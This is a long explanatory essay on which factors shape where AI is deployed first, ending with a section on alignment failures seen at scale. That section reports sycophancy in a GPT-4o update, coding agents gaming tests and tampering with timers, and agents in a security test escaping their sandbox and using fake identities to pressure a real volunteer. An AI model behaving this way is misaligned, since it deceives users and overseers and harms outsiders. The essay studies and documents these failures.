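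That same month, Utah let an AI system issue new prescriptions, but only for mild acne treatments applied to the skin, such as creams. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the pilot works. Patients pay the company, Nolla Health, at least $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their face with a phone. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The software then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards until the pilot reaches 500 patients. From then on, physicians check a 10 percent sample each month, plus any case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

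The Microsoft study doesn't quite show that permission to use AI is years behind what AI can do. The physicians in the study worked alone, while a doctor facing such a case in practice would call a specialist. The study also measured diagnoses in simulations, not whether patients recovered. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but hasn't given a start date.

The choice of task in Utah is better evidence that risk matters. Nolla picked acne because it is well understood and low in risk. The state's AI office says it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. The office has kept emergency care, unstable patients and controlled drugs out of its pilots, which data and market size don't explain.

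Danger also makes evidence more expensive, with or without a regulator. Suppose a treatment seriously harms a fraction *r* of patients. The chance that *n* patients in a row escape harm is $(1-r)^n$, and this falls to 5 percent when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If 100 patients are treated without a serious adverse event, a company can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of harm above about 3 percent. With 500 patients, it can rule out a rate above 0.6 percent. That limit may be reassuring for an acne cream, but for a drug where even one death in 10,000 patients would be too many, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a death to rule out that rate.

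### Driverless cars

By the same arithmetic, driverless cars need much more testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from a US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

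Google began its driverless car project, now Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026, according to the company, it was giving over 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Prospect distinguishes two reasons for such delays, caution about safety and the many unusual situations that cars meet on the road.

In the early years, self-driving cars weren't good enough to go without a human driver. Google's test cars drove about 424,000 miles in California between September 2014 and November 2015. Google estimated that they would have hit something 13 times if its test drivers hadn't taken over, or about once every 33,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles. This comparison overstates the gap, because people don't report most minor bumps, but keeping a driver in the car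 was still not excessive caution.

Permission wasn't the main obstacle in Arizona, where the governor set out rules for driverless cars in March 2018, two and a half years before Waymo opened its driverless service there to the public. That same month, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

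More recently, caution has probably mattered more. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless rides with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The estimate is imprecise because such crashes are rare, but even the low end of its range is a 39 percent reduction. Many cities still don't have the service, though caution can't explain all of the delay because Waymo also has to build cars and prepare for each new city. Unusual situations also still cause problems. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. That same month, a power cut in San Francisco left other cars stuck at dark traffic lights.

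These two causes of delay are hard to separate completely. Unusual situations delay self-driving cars because a mistake can kill someone. Chess programs also meet unfamiliar positions all the time, but that doesn't keep them off the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor think taking risks also hurts companies commercially. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and eventually sold its driverless unit. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its California permit after the 2023 accident, and then lost its funding. Waymo was more careful and now leads. This explanation is plausible, but Waymo also started earlier and has a very rich parent company, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of caution from those advantages.

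Tesla's approach suggests that the speed of deployment depends partly on who is responsible for a crash. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving but requires the car's owner to supervise it and take over when necessary. By early 2023 the software was in more than 300,000 cars in the US. When Tesla launched its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it started with a handful of cars and put an employee in each one. The difference is partly technical, since software doesn't have to drive as well when someone is supervising it. But supervision also lets Tesla argue that the owner should pay for a crash.

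### Dangerous uses that spread quickly

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not seen rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are a counterexample. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 72 percent had tried one and about half used them at least a few times a month. Most of this adoption took place within three years, with no licence and no trial on 100 users, although the harms that families allege in court include suicide.

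General assistants spread even faster. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care. Many of the questions concern insurance or general information, but others describe symptoms. Since October 2025, OpenAI's rules have forbidden people to use its services for personal medical or legal advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved. Users have to decide for themselves whether a health question counts as a request for such advice, and someone with a rash can't easily tell.

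The risk is real. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave almost 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would. Users left out important details or overlooked the right answer among several suggestions. This is much weaker evidence of safety than a state regulator would accept for acne cream, though it doesn't prove that chatbots made people worse off.

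Military use is the most dangerous counterexample, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out of their analysis. Much military use is office work. The US defense department's GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, offers chatbots to about three million staff. But armed forces also use AI to choose and hit targets. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's military was using AI to sift intelligence and identify targets, and that its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen almost 200-fold after the attack of October 2023. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports that in Ukraine, software that steers a drone to its target raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. When the gain is that large, a commander may think it riskier to wait than to deploy the software.

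A seller's caution may do little to slow a military customer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI models weren't reliable enough. The defense department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A month earlier, the department had told its staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

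### Who pays for the error?

These cases fit the hypothesis that risk slows deployment mainly where the people who decide whether to deploy bear the consequences of errors. The table sorts examples by how much harm a serious error can do and by who bears most of it.

| | The seller, or the firm or professional using the system, pays | Customers, bystanders or the public pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | Coding and office work: fast | Advertising and most recommendations: fast |
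| **Large harm** | Driverless taxis, prescribing, reading scans without a doctor: slow | Companion chatbots, health questions to general assistants, military targeting: fast |

In the bottom row, only the uses on the left are deployed slowly, so the size of the harm is not enough to slow deployment.

The table alone is weak evidence because it has few examples and they differ in other ways. For instance, a chatbot reaches a new user through a web page, while a taxi service needs cars. Comparisons within medicine are fairer. Someone with acne can describe it to a general assistant and get a suggested treatment without a doctor's review. The same person using Nolla's service in its first stage must wait for two physicians to approve the prescription. The medical problem is the same, but only Nolla and its physicians are answerable for a prescription. Computer-aided detection for mammograms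 also fits this pattern, since radiologists collected the extra Medicare payment while patients had the unnecessary biopsies.

Other cases fit less well. Lawyers who cite court cases invented by a chatbot can lose money and reputation, yet by the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had found several hundred legal decisions involving invented material. Fines are often small compared with the value of the hours AI saves. In a well-known early case in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Financial firms also adopted automated trading quickly, even though they bore the losses from its errors. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Losses from errors therefore have to be large compared with the expected gain before they slow deployment.

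People who ask a chatbot about chest pain are another difficulty for the hypothesis, since they decide to use it and also suffer if its answer is wrong. But they don't know how often the chatbot is wrong, and the alternative may be an expensive appointment in three weeks. A hospital has lawyers and insurers who estimate the cost of errors in advance, which most people at home can't do.

### When the costs come back

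One reply is that this pattern won't last, because injured people sue and governments pass laws. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarizing Narayanan and Kapoor, says new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the owners of American meatpacking plants, mines and steamboats, who competed by neglecting safety until regulation held them responsible for it.

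Safety regulation does follow risky technologies, but sometimes only after decades. Regular steamboat service began in the United States in 1807, and Congress didn't create an effective inspection system until 1852. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and the first major federal law on car safety came in 1966.

Responses to harm have come faster in more recent cases, though not always soon enough to affect early adoption. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, opened to the public in September 2022. It stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, and California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. By then most American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system it had introduced in 2015.

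Regulators can respond to harm from automated trading within weeks. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators approved new automatic trading halts the next month. The losses were immediate and visible, and they hit investors with money and lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a car crash is fairly easy to trace to the car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media recommendation feeds cause, so companies have felt less pressure to change them.

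A company can also deploy more slowly because it expects lawsuits, which may be part of why Waymo expanded so carefully. Lawsuits have this effect only if the company expects victims to identify the cause and be able to sue. People harmed by bad medical advice may never realize that the advice caused the harm, and US law generally bars claims against the government over what its forces do in combat.

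## Which factor best explains the order when they conflict?

Comparing programming with home care can't show which factor determines the order, because nearly all the factors favour programming. Most comparisons between domains have the same problem, since a domain favoured by one factor tends to be favoured by the others.

### How the causes feed each other

The process often starts when an employer with a large payroll buys ordinary software to save money. Its staff begin to work on screen, and their work leaves records. Developers train models on such records, or pay experts to produce more data where they expect revenue. Once a model can do the work, employers have a reason to deploy it, and its use produces more data. They also have to decide whether errors would do too much damage to let AI work alone.

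In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the data that AI produces in use can turn a head start into a permanent lead. If data from one task is no help with any other, an early lead in data can last indefinitely when

$$\sigma \times \eta > 1$$

Here *σ* measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and *η* measures how much extra data raises AI's productivity. If *σ* is 3 and *η* is 0.5, their product is 1.5 and the lead can last. If *σ* is 1 and *η* is still 0.5, the product is 0.5 and tasks with little data eventually catch up. A researcher who studied an economy with the first set of values years later would find that data and automation are correlated, even if the original head start was an accident.

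No study follows the whole chain, but several test one link.

| Link | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| Money leads to digitization | US hospitals that could and couldn't get payments for electronic records |
| Digitization leads to AI use | Comparisons between sectors, but only weakly, since Gan found that AI use and cloud use almost coincide |
| Data lead to products | Chinese facial recognition firms whose police contracts supplied more or less video |
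| Larger markets lead to products | New drugs as the American population aged |
| Capability leads to use | Exposure scores compared with what workers report, as in Henseke's European study |
| Liability slows delegation | The same medical problem with and without a company that must answer for the advice |

The causes overlap in Lee and colleagues' data on agent instructions. The availability of suitable AI tools, measured by Eloundou and colleagues' index, accounts for 44 percent of the variation between occupations in delegation to agents. Pay and education account for 35 percent. Together they account for 53 percent, less than the 79 percent they would explain if they did not overlap. Availability alone accounts for 18 percentage points of the combined figure, pay and education alone account for 9, and the remaining 26 could be due to either.

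The link between pay and delegation also shrinks by about two-fifths when Lee and colleagues compare occupations with similar tools available. People delegate well-paid work to agents partly because current AI suits it. But the wage bill depends on the number of workers as well as their pay, so pay per worker alone doesn't fully test the market explanation.

### An index built from causes

Most exposure indexes ask what AI can do. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, instead scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four possible reasons why AI might find them easy. The index draws on Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox. Each task gets a score of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means easiest to automate, for each of these:

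- performance variance (*PV*): how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task;
- tacit knowledge (*TK*): how little the task depends on experience that is hard to put into words;
- data abundance (*DA*): how many digital examples of the task exist;
- algorithmic gap (*AG*): how small an advantage the human brain has at the task.

An occupation's score is

$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot 0.25\,(PV_i + TK_i + DA_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

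where *w* is 2 for tasks that are central to the occupation and 1 for the rest. Suppose an occupation has one central task that averages 1.75 over the four scores and one minor task that averages 0.5. Its score is (2 × 1.75 + 0.5) / 3, or about 1.33.

Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. The index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' measure. But language models supplied all the ratings, and Schaal tested the index only against other indexes, not against data on actual AI use. One of the three models failed to rate about 40 percent of the tasks and gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title, which is probably why pharmacy technicians ended up in the top five.

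The separate scores are more useful here than the average. Schaal compared each with nine older measures at once. With the other eight held constant, occupations rated fully exposed on Eloundou's measure score 0.74 points higher on data abundance than those rated unexposed. The difference is 1.06 points for the algorithmic gap and under 0.2 for each of the other two scores. Data therefore seem to matter, but the algorithmic gap follows exposure more closely. However, Schaal instructed the models rating the gap to consider whether someone could do the task "purely through digital interfaces", so this score partly measures digitization.

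Another index shows how much this matters. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models judge how easily developers could train AI on each task by reinforcement learning. The 44 percent of tasks that need a body score 0. The models rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how reliably someone can check the result and how easily software can simulate the setting. Across all occupations, the index correlates at 0.91 with Eloundou's main measure. Without the physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38, or to −0.10 with the human-rated version of Eloundou's measure.

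Much of the agreement between these indexes comes from the fact that language models can't do physical work. Within desk work, the jobs where AI saves time are not always the ones it can easily be trained to do. Writers and physicists can save time with a language model, but their output is hard to check or simulate. Power plant operators work little with text, yet their instruments give immediate feedback. The ease-of-training index also has no clear link with salary once seniority is taken into account, so pay and ease of training vary separately, and researchers could use that to distinguish their effects.

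### Mathematics, a tiny market with excellent checking

Research mathematics is one of the best fields for telling the factors apart. The United States employs only a few thousand people with the job title of mathematician. Even with some 50,000 college mathematics teachers included at $100,000 each, the wage bill would be roughly $5 billion, compared with about $195 billion for software developers. Open problems also have no recorded solutions for a model to imitate. But mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

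AI advanced early in mathematics despite the field's small wage bill, which suggests that the wage bill does not determine what AI can do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months of 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent of these results came with a complete Lean proof, and that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

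One reply is that mathematics does have a market, because AI companies want it for their own purposes. Practice on mathematics was one of the first ways they trained models to reason, and a famous proof is excellent publicity. Direct sales are unlikely to explain their interest, since the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no immediate practical use for any of the October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does expect some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them.

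The reply explains why companies tried, but not why they succeeded. A robot that could look after a frail person at home would also bring plenty of publicity, and a much larger market, but nobody has built one. The attempts were also cheap. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the computing needed to solve an earlier set of ten problems cost about $2,000 in total. Even at $1,000 each, all 4,000 problems in the later set would have cost $4 million. Training the model cost far more, and no AI company publishes how much of that spending went on mathematics, so a very large effort could still partly explain their success.

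The results in mathematics also show only what AI can do, not how many mathematicians now hand over their work to it. AI companies obtained many of these results themselves. Someone still has to choose the problem and check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

### Large markets and urgent needs that still wait

Construction is the opposite case. About six million Americans work in construction trades, and their wages total around $400 billion, twice the total for software developers. Yet on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's 0-to-100 index, construction scores 7.6, the lowest of 22 occupational groups, while computing and mathematics score 56.1. Construction workers also rank near the bottom for AI use. Their work leaves few usable records and happens in a different place every month, and the size of the market hasn't made up for that.

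A large wage bill hasn't been enough to get elder care automated either. About four million home care aides earn $34,900 each, or around $140 billion a year in total. But the low pay per aide is an obstacle, because a robot that replaced one aide would have to cost less than $34,900 a year to run, including the purchase price spread over its life. It is harder to replace many low-paid workers profitably than a few specialists who earn the same total.

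Robots can't yet do some physical work, and they usually cost too much for the work they can do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They can do much of the work in driving and warehouses, but little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled places. They compete with people on price for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at the past rate, and there is no breakthrough like the one in computer vision around 2012, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Price may therefore be what delays automation in warehouses, whereas nursing homes first need robots that can do the work.

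Domains with great need and good data but nobody to pay are harder to find, partly because products that companies never built usually go unrecorded. The closest example is probably India's monsoon forecasts, which reached small farmers because the agriculture ministry sent them out. Need and data weren't enough without a payer, but someone other than the farmers could fill that role.

### Ranking six domains by hand

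Counting such cases one at a time makes it easy to pick the ones that suit a theory. Spearman's rank correlation is a simple way to consider several at once. It compares two rankings of the same *n* items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The table ranks six domains by deployment as of late 2026 and by each factor. A rank of 1 means the earliest deployment or the most of that factor, except for risk, where it means the least harm from errors. Only the wage bills are based on measured quantities, rounded from US employment and pay statistics. The other factor columns are judgements, though Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores support placing computing above office work and office work far above construction.

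| Domain | Deployment | Data | Digitization | Wage bill (rough, $ billion) | Need | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (195) | 6 | 3 |
| Customer service | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (115) | 4 | 1 |
| Office administration | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 (700) | 5 | 2 |
| Radiology | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 (15) | 2 | 6 |
| Construction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 (400) | 3 | 4 |
| Home care | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 (140) | 1 | 5 |

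For digitization, the differences from the deployment ranks are 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 8, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.77$$

For the wage bill, the differences are 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2. The squares add up to 34, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 34}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.03$$

Digitization seems to explain the order well and the wage bill not at all, but the wage bill's result depends on which domains we compare. Suppose we replace construction with roofing, a single construction trade with a wage bill of perhaps $7 billion. Roofing can keep construction's place in the deployment column because roofers are among the 20 occupations with the least delegation to agents in Lee and colleagues' ranking of 748. But its wage bill ranks last, so software, home care, customer service and radiology each move up one place in the wage bill column. The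 squared rank differences now add up to 20, and the wage bill's correlation with deployment rises to 0.43, while digitization's stays at 0.77.

Counting more building jobs as one domain raises the domain's wage bill, even though nothing about AI or the building trade has changed. Any claim that AI follows the largest markets therefore depends heavily on how wide the domains are. Digitization doesn't have this problem because it is an average over the work.

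Even a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence with six domains, since two unrelated rankings would correlate at least that strongly, in either direction, about one time in ten. The ranking also can't separate digitization from data, because those two columns have a correlation of 0.94.

### Capability, deployment and full automation

When the factors conflict, the ease of checking the work best explines the order in which AI becomes capable in different domains, as long as the work is digital. It accounts for AI's success in mathematics, where the market is tiny, and for the difference between writing and programming, which are both desk work. Recorded data still matter because a model needs some initial ability before it can improve through practice. Money matters less directly, by paying for graders and examples, and it could eventually change the order if companies spent it on neglected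 fields.

Deployment depends first on capability and digitization, then on whether someone will pay. Price seems to matter less to businesses once AI can do a digital task. In Anthropic's September 2025 data, the tasks businesses used Claude for most tended to cost more. Liability can still prevent the use of AI for tasks it can do. Eloundou and colleagues rate a language model as able to speed up drug refill authorization considerably, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it by March 2026. In such cases, who bears the cost of an error is a better guide than how much harm the error could do.

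None of the five factors predicts full automation of a whole occupation, at least so far. Nearly all of them favour programming, which ranked first, at 75 percent, in Anthropic's March 2026 measure of how much of each occupation's work people use Claude for. The measure includes assistance at half weight, so 75 percent doesn't mean that AI does three-quarters of the work. In the same measure, 30 percent of American workers were in occupations where Claude was used too rarely to count.

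*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so human attention had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. Both studies come from a company that sells agents, and its customers are unlikely to be typical. If the studies are right, occupations may shrink for years through unfilled vacancies before any disappear.

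AI companies already have some of the figures that would help explain the order. If they published what they spent on training in each field, along with models' scores before and after, researchers could see whether mathematics improved faster per dollar or received more money. Researchers would also need to track the share of tasks that AI finishes without a person, using the same definition in every domain. The strongest test would be an experiment in which a foundation chose 40 neglected fields, paid for data and automatic graders in a random half, and then compared the two halves on what AI can do and how much people use it. The foundation could also promise to buy a working product in some of the other 20 fields, which would show what a paying customer adds when the data stay the same.

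## Where have alignment failures appeared at scale so far?

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Recommendation feeds are near the top of the order of deployment, and they provide one of the best-measured cases of software competently pursuing the wrong thing. Twitter, now called X, introduced a ranked feed in 2016 and had more than 200 million daily users by 2022. People open such a feed hoping for posts they will be glad to have read, but Twitter's software predicted what each person would do with each post, such as like it, reply to it or stay on it for two minutes. In simplified form, it ranked posts by

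$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where *p* is the chance that the person takes action *k*, and *w* is the weight Twitter gave that action. The weights Twitter published in April 2023 counted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply, while an insulting political post has a 1 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply. If a like counts as 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13, and the insult scores 0.01 + 0.54, or 0.55.

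Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how this kind of ranking affected real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about every tweet. Unlike many earlier studies, this comparison holds constant whom people had chosen to follow.

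Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the plain list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about that side after seeing the ranked tweets, by 0.17. They also wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than those in the plain list, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

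The feed therefore served the company's aim but failed its users on politics, so it was an alignment failure rather than a malfunction. The failure was narrower than critics often suggest, because across all tweets people slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. It also has no obvious remedy. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted, and it was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side.

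Later research suggests that replies are part of the cause. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users in autumn 2024. The ranking tended to favour posts that conflicted with the values users professed, although posts from accounts they followed tended to fit those values. Replies were only 6.8 percent of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed, and people often reply to posts that annoy them. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the algorithm's prediction of whether a user would reply had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said that X had since given that prediction 15 times more weight for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

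It is less clear whether any of this changes people for long. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Moving people onto the ranked feed increased their use of X and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on how much they disliked the other party. Moving people off the ranked feed didn't shift their views back, perhaps because they kept following the accounts they had found through it.

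### A health score that predicted spending

AI was deployed in medicine later than in social media, but one of medicine's clearest alignment failures came from a simple kind of software that US health systems already used widely by 2019. The health systems wanted to find patients with complex illnesses and give them extra help. No record shows how much care each patient needed, so the software predicted cost, which is in billing records.

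Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly will rank the first patient as needing more help, because the second patient's untreated illness lowers spending and is therefore counted as good health.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared a healthcare algorithm's risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on treating them. Correcting the difference would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, the algorithm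 guided care for more than 70 million people in the United States. But the measurements come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so they don't establish the size of the gap across all 70 million people.

This was an alignment failure rather than a plain error because the software worked as designed, but people had picked the wrong target. It would have passed an ordinary accuracy test because it predicted costs well. Obermeyer's team noticed the problem only by checking the scores against something the software had not been built to predict. They later developed a corrected version with much less bias.

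### Chatbots that agree too much

General assistants reached hundreds of millions of people before anyone measured how the assistants' flattery affected them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users that spring. The update was meant to make the model more helpful, but VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model praised virtually any idea, a behavior researchers call sycophancy, and that users posted examples of it supporting delusions and destructive plans.

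OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. A small invented example shows how that can happen. Say a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

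$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.3w$$

which is true for any *w* above 0.25. At a weight of 0.2 the frank reply still wins, so a modest change to the mixture can reverse what the model learns.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of them checked for sycophancy before release. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but this was poor reassurance because the model had been trained partly on user approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later called the release the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

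This alignment failure is well documented because the developer has described both the proxy and the result. How much harm it did is unknown. It lasted only four days, and nobody has published a count of people who acted on bad encouragement.

Lawsuits make much graver, but so far unproven, claims about chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

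Even if the states win, their cases may not all involve alignment failures. A chatbot that feeds a delusion because training rewarded agreement is pursuing a proxy. One that misses a suicidal message because its safeguards work badly in long conversations has a fault rather than a misaligned goal. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations went on. Overstating a product's safety would be the company's own conduct, whatever the model did.

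Companion chatbots are harder to judge. Their users want company or comfort, but a business that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to train its chatbot to keep them talking. Outsiders mostly don't know what companion models were trained on. Families of teenagers who died or harmed themselves sued Character.AI, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of the suits, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the harm or why. Most American teenagers have tried a companion chatbot, so an alignment failure could affect many people, but the public evidence of one is less clear than in the GPT-4o case.

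### Coding agents that game the tests

Automatic tests are the usual proxy for whether code works, and coding models have repeatedly learned to pass them without writing code that works. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in February 2025, described the model writing code that returned the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the general problem. The card for the next generation reported much less of this behavior, so developers can reduce it.

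METR found more elaborate cases in June 2025 when it examined attempts by OpenAI's o3 at research and software tasks. In one, the model was supposed to make a program run faster but instead tampered with the timer so that the program always appeared fast. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on one set of research engineering tasks but in under 1 percent on a larger set of mostly software tasks. When METR asked the model ten times whether conduct like this matched what users wanted, it answered no every time, which makes it unlikely that the model had simply misunderstood.

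Quoting any single rate could mislead, because the rates range from under 1 percent to 30 percent. METR suggested that models cheated more on the research tasks partly because they could see the scoring code. Ordinary programming rarely involves visible scoring code, and nobody publishes how often agents game the tests in customers' projects. But the problem persists. In a technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI called reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations", and companies that build training environments worry about it too.

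### Security tests that reached real people

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took the same approach to a harder task, but this time they acted outside the test. The institute had set several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

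According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of these came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

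Other laboratories reported related incidents that summer. Anthropic said that systems it was testing had hacked three outside companies without anyone noticing at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Meta disclosed a case in August (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

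Some experts blame the people who set up the tests. They say the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents came from preventable weaknesses in test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), which also notes that the models were trying to finish their assigned tests. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, likewise attributes the Anthropic case to misconfiguration.

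AISI's own account gives this view some support. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A careless setup explains how an agent could reach a stranger, but not why it lied to that person, which nobody at the institute wanted.

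The agent would have a better excuse if it thought the stranger was part of the simulation, since lies told in a scene it believed was fictional are weaker evidence of misalignment. AISI's incident report describes the evidence on this as mixed, and AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI's October follow-up on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack calls the events alignment failures in its title. The incident report also warns that AISI saw only a few such events, under conditions unlike those for public users.

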